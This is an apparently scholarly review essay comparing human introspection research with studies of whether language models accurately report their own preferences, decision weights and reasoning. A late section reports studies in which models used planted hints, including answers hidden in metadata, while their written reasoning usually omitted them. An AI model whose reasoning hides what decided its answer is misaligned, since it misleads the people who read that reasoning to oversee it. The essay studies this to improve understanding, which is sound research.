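Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, used a matched observer and found no advantage. They first looked for odd behavior in replies to real users' prompts. In 26 of 30 attempts, for example, Gemma-3-27B misdescribed the numbers that a piece of code could produce. When they renamed "max" and "min" in the code to "a" and "b", the model made this mistake only once in 30 attempts. From many such investigations, they produced claims that a particular edit would change a particular behavior. They counted a claim as true if the edit changed the behavior's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and false if it changed it by at most 15.

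They then trained two versions each of Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to judge such claims, one on about 24,000 claims about itself and one on the same number about the other model. Neither model judged claims about itself better than the other model trained to judge them. Claude Opus 4.8, which had no training on either model and saw only the conversation and the claim, did about as well as all four trained versions or slightly better.

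Training clearly improved the accuracy of the models' self-reports, but the improvement alone doesn't show that they learned to introspect, because a capable outsider could be just as accurate by reading the conversation. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use such self-reports.

### Why the results differ

| Study | What the model reported | Comparison | Advantage of self-reports |
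|---|---|---|---|
| Binder and colleagues | A property of a short reply | Different model, same training data | 13 to 17 points for Llama and GPT-4o |
| Binder and colleagues | Whether "Are you sure?" would change its answer | Different model, same training data | None |
| Song, Mahowald and Hu | Which sentence or word is better | Untrained models, including near twins | None beyond similarity |
| Song and colleagues | Its sampling temperature | Different untrained models | None |
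| Li and colleagues | The effect of removing a hint | Different model, same training data | 25 points |
| Li and colleagues | What its features respond to | Close relatives, same training data | None |
| Mayne and colleagues | Reasons for a verdict | Other families' explanations of the same verdict | 2 to 4 points of normalized gain |
| Karvonen and colleagues | Whether an edit would change its behavior | Different model, same training data | None |

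Neither training nor the choice of observer explains the pattern by itself. Mayne and colleagues found an advantage without training, while Karvonen and colleagues found none after extensive training. The choice of observer does matter, since an advantage over an unrelated model can disappear when the observer is closely related, as it did for features. But Karvonen and colleagues found a tie between two unrelated models, Qwen and a Llama model of the same size, essentially the same pairing that had produced the 25-point gap on hints.

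The difference in tasks seems to explain more. A model can work out its answer to a multiple-choice question with and without a hint and compare the two, while an observer has to learn which questions the other model gets wrong and how easily hints sway it. Self-simulation should help a great deal with this, as it would with predicting the second character of a one-word reply. It should help much less with the claims in Karvonen and colleagues' study, which were mostly about longer replies and how often something would happen over many attempts. In that study, both models also read the target's original reply before judging the claim, so the observer didn't have to guess it.

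This explanation is plausible but untested, and it may not cover the "Are you sure?" question, which also concerned a short answer. A model would have to simulate its first answer, the challenge and then its second answer, which may have been too hard without writing anything down.

Karvonen and colleagues offer two other explanations. The effect may be fragile, or models may have to learn what the target generally does before they can learn to use private information. They would learn the target's general behavior quickly on a narrow task, but 24,000 examples might not be enough for varied claims. If the second explanation is right, training on much more data should eventually give the self-trained model an advantage. The self-simulation account predicts an advantage sooner, with the same amount of data, if the researchers restrict the claims to short replies.

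How researchers train a model can still affect whether its explanations match its current behavior. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to say how its answers would change if a cue were missing. All the training explanations described the model as it was before training. The researchers also added a penalty to keep the model's ordinary behavior close to the original, but it still changed a little. Where the old and new behavior called for different explanations, the model's explanation matched its new behavior 79% of the time for hints on multiple-choice questions, 82% for moral judgments of people's stories, and 63% for refusals of requests. Without the penalty, the explanations matched the old behavior better.

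Binder and colleagues had found something similar in GPT-4o. After they changed its behavior by training it on another model's replies, it predicted its new behavior with 35.4% accuracy and its old behavior with 21.7%. These models' predictions evidently did not come from a fixed self-description. Self-simulation would also explain this, since a model that works out its reply afresh will use its current habits.

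### What a win or a tie can mean

A model may predict itself better than an observer does because it learns facts about itself more easily, even if those facts are available to both. Li and colleagues found that, after training on under 1% of their data, Llama had reached 71% of its final score for describing its own features, while Qwen had reached only 35% of a lower final score. Results from closely related models suggest that much of this head start came from the familiar format of the activations.

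The observer, B, may also have been at a disadvantage because Binder and colleagues trained it with questions that asked what "you" would do, although the correct answers described A. Early tests led them to think this did no harm. But Guo and colleagues report that models trained on explanations of a similar model from another family often describe themselves more accurately than they describe that model. If B similarly simulates itself when asked about A, part of A's advantage comes from B answering about the wrong model. Researchers could check whether B's wrong answers about A correctly describe B.

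A tie is also ambiguous, because the model may have private information that it cannot use without more training, or the observer may be able to infer the same facts from the text. The tie in Karvonen and colleagues' study is stronger evidence than most ties between people, because the evidence was closely matched and each test used well over a thousand claims. But it came from two small models, and GPT-3.5's tiny advantage suggests that weak models may be unable to do what stronger ones can. The largest models in these matched comparisons, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, date from 2024 and are far behind those now in use.

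## Reported reasons compared with measured decision weights

Most of the models in those comparisons had to say what they would answer, but Nisbett and Wilson wanted to know whether people can say how much each feature of a situation influenced them. The job applicant experiment compared only group averages, but White and MacCoun measured influences for each individual, from ratings of many fictitious people. Researchers can do the same with choices, by having one person choose many times between options that differ in several ways at once. They work out from the choices how heavily each attribute counted for that person, then compare these decision weights with the ones the person reports. (Decision weights are unrelated to the numerical weights inside a language model, which researchers also call parameters.)

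### Working back from choices to weights

Suppose a renter chooses between two homes, A and B, that differ in size and traffic. A common way to model the choice is:

score = (size weight × size difference) + (traffic weight × traffic difference)

probability of choosing A = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−score))

Each difference is A's value minus B's, divided by the attribute's full range, which puts floor space and traffic on the same scale. Say the renter's weights are 2 for size and −3 for traffic. If A is larger by half the range but has more traffic by 0.4 of the range, then:

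score = 2 × 0.5 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.2

probability of choosing A = 1 ÷ (1 + e^0.2) ≈ .45

With only 0.1 more traffic, the score would be 0.7 and the probability about .67.

The researcher sees only the choices and infers the weights from them using logistic regression, a standard statistical method that finds the weights that make the observed choices most probable. The researcher can learn very little from one choice, but after a hundred, a renter who keeps giving up space for a quiet street will have a large negative weight for traffic. Each renter's weights are estimated separately, so another renter may have the opposite weights without affecting this result.

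The fitted weights describe a pattern in behavior, as *JudgeProfile* (2026) points out about language models that judge answers. They don't show that anyone adds up a score. A renter who takes the bigger home unless the traffic is unbearable will also get a weight for traffic, although she ignores it most of the time.

### People choosing homes and films

Morris, Carlson, Kober and Crockett used a refined version of this design in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (2025). Across three studies, 723 Americans each made 100 choices between hypothetical rental homes or between real films. Every option had nine attributes, such as kitchen quality or dialogue. Those who chose films later had to watch the trailer of one they had picked. Afterwards, participants reported how much they had cared about each attribute and which values they preferred.

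Morris and colleagues allowed for three common shortcuts. A person might choose based on a single attribute, treat every attribute she cares about as equally important, or consider only which option is better on each attribute, not by how much. Only 40% of participants seemed to use none of these. Researchers in the 1970s and 1980s had assumed that everybody weighed and added up all the attributes, so they may have measured many people's weights wrongly and then attributed the mismatch to inaccurate self-reports.

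The correlation between a person's nine reported weights and nine fitted weights averaged .80 and .86 in the two studies of homes and .57 in the study of films. Around half the people choosing homes relied on one attribute and could get a perfect correlation by naming it, but the averages without such people were still .75, .82 and .52. The researchers described the first task to 147 decision scientists, most of whom expected a lower correlation. Their average prediction was .44, and only three predicted .80 or higher. People described their shortcuts less accurately. Between 35% and 47% got the whole method right, compared with 17% expected from guessing.

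Another 421 people served as observers. Each watched all 100 choices of one participant, clicking on the same options, and then answered the same questions about that participant. Only the observers earned a bonus for accuracy, but their average correlation was still lower than the participants', at about .63 for homes (.17 lower) and .32 for films (.25 lower). MacCoun's observers had done as well as the actors, but his experiment was so imprecise that it could have missed an actor advantage as large as the one for homes.

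This advantage could still come from private knowledge rather than introspection. A renter who has long known that she can't sleep near a busy road could correctly report a heavy weight for traffic without having noticed its effect on any of her 100 decisions. Morris and colleagues looked for signs of such knowledge and found that people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, and that observers were no better at describing people demographically similar to themselves. These results are only modest evidence against the explanation, because a renter can know that she sleeps lightly without any experience of renting, and an observer of the same age and race would not know this about her.

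Some people may also have settled on a rule, such as always taking the bigger home, and remembered it. Wilson's revised view would allow for privileged access here, because conscious thought produced the choices. The task may have encouraged such rules, since it presented attributes in tables, repeated the same kind of choice many times, and told people at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing. But people who used several attributes still reported their weights well, so simple rules can't explain all of the accuracy.

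Morris and colleagues suggest a stronger test. Researchers would change how people weigh the attributes in a way those people could not predict, for instance with a subtle visual cue, and see whether their reports change too.

### What noise does to the correlation

A correlation of .57 can make people seem more ignorant of their reasons than they are, because the reported and measured weights both contain errors. People choose inconsistently, so 100 choices can give only a rough estimate of nine weights. Someone may also rate an attribute's importance as 60 out of 100 one day and 75 the next without changing her mind.

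The reliability of a measure is the share of its variation that reflects real differences rather than noise. To estimate it for fitted weights, a researcher can fit them separately to two halves of a person's choices and see how well they agree. If the errors in the two measures are unrelated:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of fitted weights × reliability of reported weights)

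With reliabilities of .7 and .6, a true correlation of .8 becomes:

.8 × √(.7 × .6) ≈ .52

Even perfect self-knowledge would produce a correlation of only about .65. Noise may therefore explain some of the poor results in the mood studies, where each woman supplied about sixty days of data.

Noise in the reports might explain why participants did better than observers. Observers could have formed an equally good idea of the weights but used the scale less consistently. Researchers could check this by asking both groups to report the weights twice. Noise in the fitted weights can't explain the difference, because the researchers compared both groups' reports with the same fitted weights.

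Noise in fitted weights is easier to reduce with language models because they can make as many choices as the researcher wants. In *JudgeProfile*, the reliability of the models' fitted weights ranged from .911 to .986. Even a reliability of .911 would reduce a correlation by only about 5%.

Small errors matter more if the researcher asks only which attribute was most important. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, put this question to GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano and two smaller open models. The models chose, for example, between two drugs rated low, medium or high on efficacy, safety and two other attributes. Weights fitted to earlier choices correctly predicted 80% of new ones, but the models named the attribute with the largest fitted contribution only 61% of the time.

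Many of the mismatches occurred where the top two contributions were nearly equal. In those cases, the model's answer differed from the fitted weights 42% of the time, compared with 11% where one attribute was clearly ahead. Still, the fitted weights were usually the better guide to what mattered. In 314 cases of disagreement, Freedman and Toni removed one attribute from the question and asked again. The choice changed 59% of the time when they removed the attribute with the largest fitted contribution, and 36% when they removed the one the model had named.

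### Planting random preferences in a model

A model that says it chose a drug for its safety may only be repeating what most people think about drugs. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, prevented this by giving models preferences that nobody could guess. They invented 100 characters, each with one type of choice to make. Macbeth, for example, always chose between condos, and Thor between refrigerators. The researchers gave each of the five attributes in a choice a random weight between −100 and 100, so Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones.

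They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character, without ever stating the characters' weights. They then had the models make new choices and fitted weights to those choices. The fitted weights correlated with the characters' weights at .84 for GPT-4o and .87 for GPT-4o-mini, so both models had learned the preferences fairly well. In separate conversations, the models considered a pair of options and reported how heavily they were weighting each attribute, without stating a choice, so they had no choices of their own to infer the weights from.

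GPT-4o's reports correlated .54 with its fitted weights, and GPT-4o-mini's correlated .50. When Plunkett and colleagues asked the original models, which had not learned the preferences, the same questions, the correlations were .10 and −.01, so common opinion evidently contributed very little to the higher correlations.

Noise in the fitted weights can't explain much of the remaining error. A measure can't correlate with anything more strongly than the square root of its reliability, so the correlation of .84 means that GPT-4o's fitted weights had a reliability of at least .84², or about .71. Without that noise, the correlation of .54 would have been at most .54 ÷ .84, or about .64. The reports also contained noise, but the researchers reduced it by averaging ten reports per character.

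The researchers then trained the models to report their weights, fine-tuning them on the correct weights for half the characters and testing them on the other half, then swapping the halves. The correlations rose to .74 for GPT-4o and .75 for GPT-4o-mini. Plunkett and colleagues compare this with the .80 that Morris and colleagues found in people, but the figures measure different things. The human figure is an average of separate correlations for each person, many of whom used only one attribute, while the model figure is a single correlation across all the characters' weights.

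### When training causes both the weights and the report

Random weights rule out guessing from common opinion, and separate conversations stop the model from reading its own choices. But fine-tuning may have taught the model what to report as well as what to choose:

```
The report depends on the decision weights:

training ---> decision weights ---> choices
                     |
                     +------------> report

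Causal bypassing:

training ---> decision weights ---> choices
   |
   +------------------------------> report
```

Researchers call the second case causal bypassing, because the training shapes the report without going through the state that the report describes. The report is accurate in both cases. The difference appears only if something else changes the weights, when the report would change in the first case but not in the second. A child raised by vegetarians may learn both to avoid meat and to say that she dislikes it. If she starts enjoying sausages at a friend's house, she may still say for a while that she dislikes meat.

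Bypassing is a plausible explanation here because the models were playing characters. Anyone who read 50 of Macbeth's choices could conclude that he likes low ceilings, and a model might learn this fact about him during fine-tuning. Singh and colleagues raise this possibility, and Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether their models were introspecting.

The same problem affects the experiment by Betley and others (2025) that Plunkett and colleagues built on. Betley's team fine-tuned models on examples of behavior such as taking risks or avoiding them. The models then described themselves as risk-seeking or risk-averse, although no training example had described them that way and the conversation contained no clues. They may have detected their new habit, but training on gambles could also strengthen the idea of risk in everything a model writes, making it both choose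 gambles and call itself bold.

Two later studies of such self-descriptions leave the question open. In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) produced accurate self-descriptions with a rank-1 adapter, a very small set of added parameters. They reproduced nearly all of the adapter's effect on behavior by adding a single vector to the model's activations. If that vector represents something like risk, it could affect the model's choices and its self-description separately, but the model might also detect the vector and report it.

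In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on data that causes emergent misalignment, where training on something narrow, such as wrong answers to trivia questions, makes a model harmful more generally. The fine-tuned model rated itself as more harmful than the original model rated itself, and its ratings fell again after further training to reverse the effect. This is encouraging for the use of such ratings as a warning sign. But each round of training could have changed the behavior and the self-description separately, so the result doesn't rule out bypassing. Researchers can avoid this problem by changing an internal state without training, as in concept injection.

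### Weights that the training had not touched

The best reply to the bypassing objection within the study by Plunkett and colleagues comes from their last experiment. They introduced 100 new characters, such as Jean Valjean choosing a cereal, and planted no preferences for them. The models used whatever preferences they already had, which the researchers measured from 100 choices per character. Training the models to report the planted weights also improved their reports of these untouched ones:

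| Weights reported | GPT-4o, before → after report training | GPT-4o-mini, before → after report training |
|---|---|---|
| Planted | .54 → .74 | .50 → .75 |
| Untouched | .46 → .71 | .40 → .70 |

The simplest form of the objection does not apply to the gain on untouched weights. Fine-tuning the models on Macbeth's choice of condos could not have taught them what to say about Valjean's choice of cereal. And because the correct answers in the report training were random, the models could not have learned from them what people generally like.

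But untouched weights, unlike random ones, come from the model's original training, which also shaped its beliefs about what people want from a cereal. If the model reports those beliefs, its reports will correlate with the cereal it chooses for Valjean even if the reports don't depend on its decision weights. This is another case of causal bypassing, with the original training as the common cause.

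The report training may then have only helped the models express what they already believed. For example, the models had to rate how heavily they had weighted each attribute from −100 to 100, with no explanation of what a negative number meant. A model that avoids noisy refrigerators might first report +80 for noise, because noise strongly affects its choices, even though its fitted weight is strongly negative. After seeing some examples, it would write −80, and the correlation would rise without the model having learned anything about its choices.

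Researchers could test this by checking how much of the gain came from corrected signs. They could also give a different model the same report training and ask it to estimate GPT-4o's weights for the new characters. If that model did as well as GPT-4o, the gain would not be evidence of privileged access.

*Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (Tang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) shows that training on accurate reports can teach a model to report an internal state without relying on that state. The researchers trained small models to report internal quantities, such as the activation of one neuron at a particular word. The models then did well on new text. But when the researchers overwrote the neuron's value, the reports often did not change to match, especially for neurons in the later layers. The models had apparently learned to estimate the value from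 other signals that usually accompany it.

Tang and colleagues then included overwritten values in the training, with the new value as the correct answer. The reports now followed the neuron much more closely and became more accurate on unfamiliar kinds of text. A neuron's activation is much simpler than a preference about cereal, but the result still shows that accurate reports on new cases, such as the improved reports on untouched weights, are not enough to rule out bypassing.

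### Knowing a preference and noticing a decision

In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) repeated the experiment with open models and no report training, and found that accurate reports appeared long after the planted choices. If training plants the choices and the reports together, one might expect both to appear at about the same time. After 1,000 training steps, the fitted weights of Qwen3-32B correlated .82 with the planted ones, but its reports correlated only .25 with its fitted weights. After 3,000 steps, the figures were .92 and .83. Smaller Qwen models learned to choose almost as well but did not learn to report their weights accurately under the same training.

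The delay shows that a model can learn preferences without being able to report them. It is weaker evidence against bypassing, since a separate route to the report might take longer to learn. Atkinson and colleagues therefore examined whether choosing and reporting used the same trained parameters. They made 32 pairs of models and trained both models in each pair on the same new character. One was built on the 3,000-step version and reported its decision weights accurately, while the other was built on the 1,000-step version and did not.

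The researchers estimated how much each part of the newly trained parameters contributed to each model's choices and to its reports. On a scale where 1 means the two patterns of contributions are identical, the accurate reporters averaged .34 and the inaccurate ones .08. They also switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task and tested the model on the other. The accurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts than the inaccurate ones to recover the same share of the training's effect.

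This is evidence that accurate reports and choices tend to have a shared source, at least in this setting. The pattern doesn't hold for every model, because some models that reported accurately had low similarity scores. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that such a model may be a "correct confabulator", which gives the right answer through a process unrelated to the one behind its choices.

The source shared by a model's choice and its report could also be a stored preference. A model might learn that Prometheus hates noise and use this both to choose his hotel and to answer questions about his tastes. The bypassing objection would then fail, because the report would depend on the same thing as the choice, but the model would not have to monitor the decision. A person can similarly know that she hates noise without noticing how noise affected her choice this afternoon. Nisbett and Wilson never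 denied that people have this kind of self-knowledge. If she relies on it to explain her choice, she will usually be right, but she may be wrong on a day when her mood or the order of the options makes noise count for less.

A further experiment by Guo and colleagues shows that models don't always rely on a stored description. They trained Qwen3-8B to explain how hints affected its answers to real questions. They also trained it to answer nonsense questions, but without explanations. The model was then right 90.5% of the time about how its answers to the nonsense questions would change without the hint. A general description of its habits could hardly cover its answers to arbitrary nonsense, so the model probably drew on whatever produced those answers.

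Self-simulation could explain this success, since the answers were short. A model could in principle estimate its decision weights the same way, by working out what it would choose if a hotel were noisier or cheaper. But this would take several imagined choices, and the models in the experiments with planted preferences had to state all five weights without writing out any reasoning. A stored preference seems the simpler explanation for those reports. To show that a model can do more than report a stored preference, an experimenter would have to change how much noise counts in one decision without changing the model's general preference, and then ask about that decision.

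## Reports made during a task and after it

When someone asks a renter about a particular choice, she can draw only on her memory of making it. A minute after choosing, she may have forgotten most of it, and a general belief about her tastes will come to mind more easily. A researcher can reduce this forgetting by having her talk while she chooses.

Psychologists long distrusted verbal reports as a form of introspection, good for suggesting ideas but not for testing them. In *Verbal Reports as Data*, Ericsson and Simon (1980) argued that researchers can treat these reports as evidence like any other if they have a theory of how people produce them, just as weighing an object relies on a theory of how the balance works.

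### What people can say while they think

According to Ericsson and Simon, people can report what they are paying attention to. This information is in short-term memory, which holds about four items and can lose them within seconds once attention moves on. Some of it passes into long-term memory, but storing a new item takes eight to ten seconds. Recalling an item later takes effort, and people may recall something similar but wrong.

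A person multiplying 45 by 17 in her head has to keep track of intermediate results, such as 315 (the product of 45 and 7), and can say them aloud as they occur. Someone adding 3 and 4 just recalls that the answer is 7, so there is no intermediate step to report. Similarly, as practice makes a task automatic, people stop attending to steps they could once have described.

Ericsson and Simon distinguish three levels of verbalization:

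- **Level 1:** The person says something that is already in words, such as the digits in the multiplication.
- **Level 2:** She puts into words something that she has in mind in another form, such as an image.
- **Level 3:** She has to do extra thinking before she can speak, for instance to pick out only the traffic hazards while driving, or to explain why she did something.

They expected the first two levels to leave the course of a person's thinking unchanged, though perhaps a little slower. Explaining can change that course, because someone who has to give reasons must look for connections she might otherwise have ignored. Later research found exceptions to the claim about the first two levels. For example, describing a face can make people worse at recognizing it.

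Some of the strongest evidence for reports made during a task comes from experiments on learning rules. Verplanck and Oskamp had people sort illustrated cards into two piles and state the rule they were following each time. When the experimenters rewarded correct sorting, people put 71.8% of the cards in the right pile but stated a suitable rule on only 48.4% of trials, so they seemed to know more than they could say. But a person who doesn't know the rule will still be right half the time. If people knew the answer for a share k of the cards and guessed the rest:

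k + (1 − k) ÷ 2 = .718

k ≈ .44

Participants therefore knew the answer for about 44% of the cards, slightly fewer than they stated a suitable rule for. Dulany and O'Connell repeated the experiment in 1963, and participants put the card where they had said they would on all but 11 of 34,408 trials.

This consistency is impressive, but stating a rule may commit a person to following it. Her report would then be accurate partly because it shaped what she did, and we would learn little from it about how she sorts cards in silence.

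### Why the 1977 questions were hard to answer

Many of the questions in the 1977 studies gave people enough information to make up an answer without remembering anything. An experimenter told one participant that he had taken more shock than average, then asked why he supposed he had. Ericsson and Simon add that most of the questions came too late for the relevant thoughts to still be in short-term memory. Some were also about information that had never been in memory at all, such as how moving a scene would have been without a passage the student had read.

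The theory therefore predicts many of the errors that Nisbett and Wilson reported, and the two sides disagree less than they first appear to. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people can know some things about their own minds, such as the focus of their attention and the intermediate results of their thinking. Ericsson and Simon point out that their theory places these same things in short-term memory. The remaining disagreement is mostly about what people could have said about their thoughts if someone had asked promptly, without suggesting an answer. The 1977 studies hardly tested this, and Ericsson and Simon admitted that they could only speculate about what the participants had been attending to.

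Their theory would be as hard to refute as Nisbett and Wilson's if its supporters could always say that people failed to report an influence because they had not attended to it. It is easier to test where it predicts in advance when reports will disappear, as in some experiments on word lists. People learned to pair A words with B words, and B words with C words. They then learned pairs of A and C words faster than people who had not seen the earlier lists. In a 1952 study, no participants reported using the B words as links, much as Nisbett and Wilson's students failed to mention "ocean-moon" when explaining why they had said "Tide".

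In 1966 Dean and Martin asked a better question. As soon as people had learned the last list, the researchers showed them each A word again and asked exactly what had come to mind when they saw it earlier. A majority reported at least one linking word. People who had practiced the last list ten more times reported fewer links, as the theory predicts for a task that is becoming automatic. Seeing an A word again might have brought its B word to mind afresh, so people may not have been remembering anything. But the faster learning seemed to come from the cases in which people reported a link, which suggests that many of the reports were correct.

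Ericsson and Simon also point to a neglected detail in Maier's two-cord experiment, in which most people did not mention the moving cord that had given them the idea. Those who said the solution came in a single step did not mention this hint, but everyone who described more than one step did. Ericsson and Simon suggest that a hint can trigger an idea at once, and that the idea then displaces it from short-term memory before the person can store the hint. The psychologist Karl Duncker had noticed that people thinking aloud often leave out information that leads straight to an action.

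If this kind of interference occurred, the reports are missing because people forgot what they had noticed. But Maier's data fit Nisbett and Wilson's view equally well, since the people who described a single step may never have noticed that the cord helped them. An experimenter could ask people what they are thinking as soon as the cord starts to swing, but the question might make them look at the cord and make a subtle hint obvious.

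If people's later reports are inaccurate because they forget, thinking aloud during a task might make those reports better. MacCoun tested this by having a third of his participants think aloud while they rated fictitious people. Their later reports of what had influenced them were not reliably more accurate than the other participants' reports, although his accuracy scores were too noisy to rule out a modest benefit.

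### Reasons for a choice that people did not make

*Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) showed that people can make surprising mistakes even when explaining a choice between two photographs. This should be an easy case for Ericsson and Simon's theory, because the person has just looked at both pictures and can explain her choice within seconds. In this first version of the swapped-faces experiment, 120 people chose between the faces in 15 pairs and explained six of their choices. The experimenter swapped the picture for three of the six.

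People noticed at most 26% of the swaps. The rest of the time, they gave reasons for a choice they had not made. The researchers call this choice blindness. People noticed only 13% of the swaps immediately, according to *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?* by Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), who later repeated the experiment. Anyone who caught one swap became more suspicious of the next picture, and when the original researchers left out everything after a person's first detection, the overall rate fell from 26% to about 20%. People noticed more swaps when they had unlimited time to choose. The similarity of the two faces made no significant difference.

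In the 2006 study, which found few differences between explanations of swapped and real choices, Johansson and colleagues encouraged some people to talk for up to a minute so that any differences would be more likely to appear. In these longer explanations, people discussing a face they had really chosen used slightly more nouns (8.9% of words against 7.8%) and slightly more positive adjectives (4.7% against 3.7%). Neither difference appeared in the explanations from 2005. The researchers made about fifty such comparisons, and chance alone would make two or three look significant.

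The researchers had also expected people to use the present tense more after a swap, since they had no real choice to look back on. But 59% of the longer explanations after a swap included a past-tense comparison of the two faces, against 45% of the longer explanations of real choices. That difference could be due to chance. Still, many people presented their reasons as something they remembered, so they were evidently not just describing the picture in front of them.

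People can give convincing reasons for choices they never made, but they may still remember their reasons for the choices they did make.

It is also unclear how much the experiment shows about introspection, because people failed to notice a change in the outside world. Someone who accepts the wrong photograph has failed to compare it with her memory of the face she chose. She may have known, while she was choosing, that she liked the other woman's smile. Or she may come to prefer the face in the wrong photograph when she looks at it again. "I like her eyes" would then be true of her present preference, though false as an account of how she chose.

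People can also make the opposite mistake. *The right face at the wrong place* (Vogel, Hall and colleagues, 2024) found that people very confidently rejected outcomes they wanted when they had reached them through an incorrect action. This suggests that people judge whether an outcome is the one they chose partly from the movement that led to it, and not only from their memory of the face.

### What a guided interview can recover

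Petitmengin and colleagues suspected that people could remember which face they had chosen but weren't trying to. They repeated the experiment with 30 students, swapping the pictures three times for each student. For two of the swaps, the experimenter immediately handed over the wrong picture and asked the student to look at it carefully and say why they had chosen it. For the other, the picture stayed face down while the experimenter spent 17 to 45 minutes interviewing the student about the choice.

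The interviewer asked the student to return to the moment when the pictures appeared, to hear the question again and see the faces as they had looked then. The interviewer then asked what happened next and how the student had compared the faces, but never why they had made the choice. When a student drifted into general explanations, the interviewer brought them back to that moment. At the end, the student turned the picture over.

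Students detected 20 of 25 swaps after a guided interview but only 16 of 48 without one, even though the interviewed students had much longer to forget the faces. This result is consistent with Ericsson and Simon's theory, which holds that people rarely make the effort to search long-term memory unless explicitly asked to. A student asked why she chose the photograph in front of her can answer by looking at it, without searching her memory.

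A less favorable explanation is that the interviews made students suspicious. The interviewer knew which pictures had been swapped, and half an hour of questions about a three-second choice could have made anyone wonder why that choice mattered. Petitmengin and colleagues reply that the interviewer never suggested anything about the faces, which they could check in the transcripts, and that the interview was meant to help people remember. This is a good answer to the worry that the interviewer revealed details of the original face, but it does not rule out suspicion.

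This is a problem because of how the researchers counted detections. If a student said nothing on seeing the wrong picture, the researchers later explained the trick and asked which pictures it had involved. Some students identified a picture by saying, for example, "This was when you asked me a lot of questions." The guided interviews all seem to have concerned swapped pictures, so a student could have been right just by guessing that the unusual trial was the fake one.

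This objection does not apply to the swaps that students noticed as soon as they saw the picture again. There were 8 such swaps out of 25 after a guided interview, and 5 out of 48 without one. But these numbers are small, and a suspicious student would also inspect the picture more closely. To measure how much suspicion contributes, researchers could give some students a guided interview about the picture they really chose and count how often they wrongly reject it.

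Petitmengin and colleagues also conclude that the students' accounts of how they chose were reliable, because the students remembered the moment of choice well. Some students said they had looked back and forth between the faces, and others said they had mentally laid one over the other like tracing paper. But a student might remember a face correctly and still invent an account of how they compared the two.

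One result supports the students' accounts. Those who described a choice as immediate had taken 1.2 seconds on average, while those who described having trouble deciding had taken 4.5 seconds. As a better check, Petitmengin and colleagues suggest comparing where students say they looked first with recordings of their eye movements.

### Hints that models use without mentioning them

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, which looks like thinking aloud. But a model also uses this text to produce its answer, so the text is part of the process as well as a possible report on it. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, warn that text is not necessarily a report on a process just because a model was trained to produce it alongside that process. They compare the problem with the gap between people's introspective reports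 and what governs their behavior.

Researchers have looked for such a gap by planting hints, much as Nisbett and Wilson planted word pairs. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions with misleading cues. In one version, the prompt began with solved examples in which the right answer was always (A). The models then tended to choose (A) and to write reasoning that supported it. Such cues lowered accuracy by up to 36 percentage points. The researchers read 426 explanations that supported the suggested answers, and only one mentioned the cue.

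In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested whether models trained to reason at length mention the hints they use to answer questions. The hints included a professor's opinion and an answer hidden in the question's metadata. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hints it used 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1's did so 39% of the time. These models are now well out of date, so the percentages are a poor guide to current ones.

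Such studies have to estimate how often a hint changed the answer, as Nisbett and Wilson did with their awareness ratio. Suppose a question has four options and a model answers A without a hint. With a hint pointing to B, it switches to B in 30 of 100 attempts and to C or D in 4. If chance accounts for the switches to C and D, about 2 each, it probably accounts for about 2 of the switches to B as well, and the hint caused the other 28. Without this correction, a researcher would fault the model for not mentioning hints it had not used.

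Duncker thought that a record of someone thinking aloud is reliable only for what it contains. Likewise, a model that doesn't mention a hint may still be able to report the hint's influence. Its task was to solve a problem, not to list everything that affected the answer. Training may also have taught it to justify answers from the facts of the question, or not to admit to using an answer it found in the metadata. Forgetting is a less likely explanation for models than for people, because the hint is still in the context window.

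A researcher could ask the model afterwards whether the hint had affected its answer. Ericsson and Simon's comparison of different questions suggests that a "yes" would be weak evidence. A person who says "yes" when asked whether she used a particular subgoal may just be agreeing. It is harder to explain how she could mention the subgoal unprompted without remembering it.

If a model doesn't mention an influence when asked an open question, that is weak evidence that it can't report the influence. A false "no" to a direct question is stronger evidence, though the model could still be giving a standard denial. The researcher should also ask about hints that had no effect, because a model might report influences that never occurred, as the readers of Updike's scene apparently did. If the model says "yes" equally often whether or not the hint affected its answer, it is probably relying on a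 theory that hints influence answers.

Training can also change what a model is able to report. In the study by Li and colleagues, an untrained model could rarely say what would happen without a hint, but after training it usually could. The training may have created this ability rather than brought out an existing one, so the result does not show that an untrained model knows about the hint's influence and leaves it out of its reports.

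The difference between what a model cannot report and what it can report but leaves out matters less to someone who reads its reasoning to find out why it gave a particular answer. If the reasoning leaves out a hint that decided the answer, the reader will be misled either way.

### Putting words in a model's mouth

The closest counterpart to choice blindness experiments in models uses prefilling, in which a user writes part of a model's reply and the model continues from there. Lindsey showed Claude models a sentence and asked for the word that came to mind, but replaced the answer with a random word such as "bread". Lindsey then asked whether the model had meant to say that word or whether it was an accident. Models typically said it was an accident.

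This looks much better than people's performance with the swapped photographs, but the task is easier. Either face in a pair is a plausible choice, while "bread" is a strange response to a sentence that has nothing to do with food. Anyone who read the conversation could guess that something had gone wrong, so a model could disown the word without introspective access.

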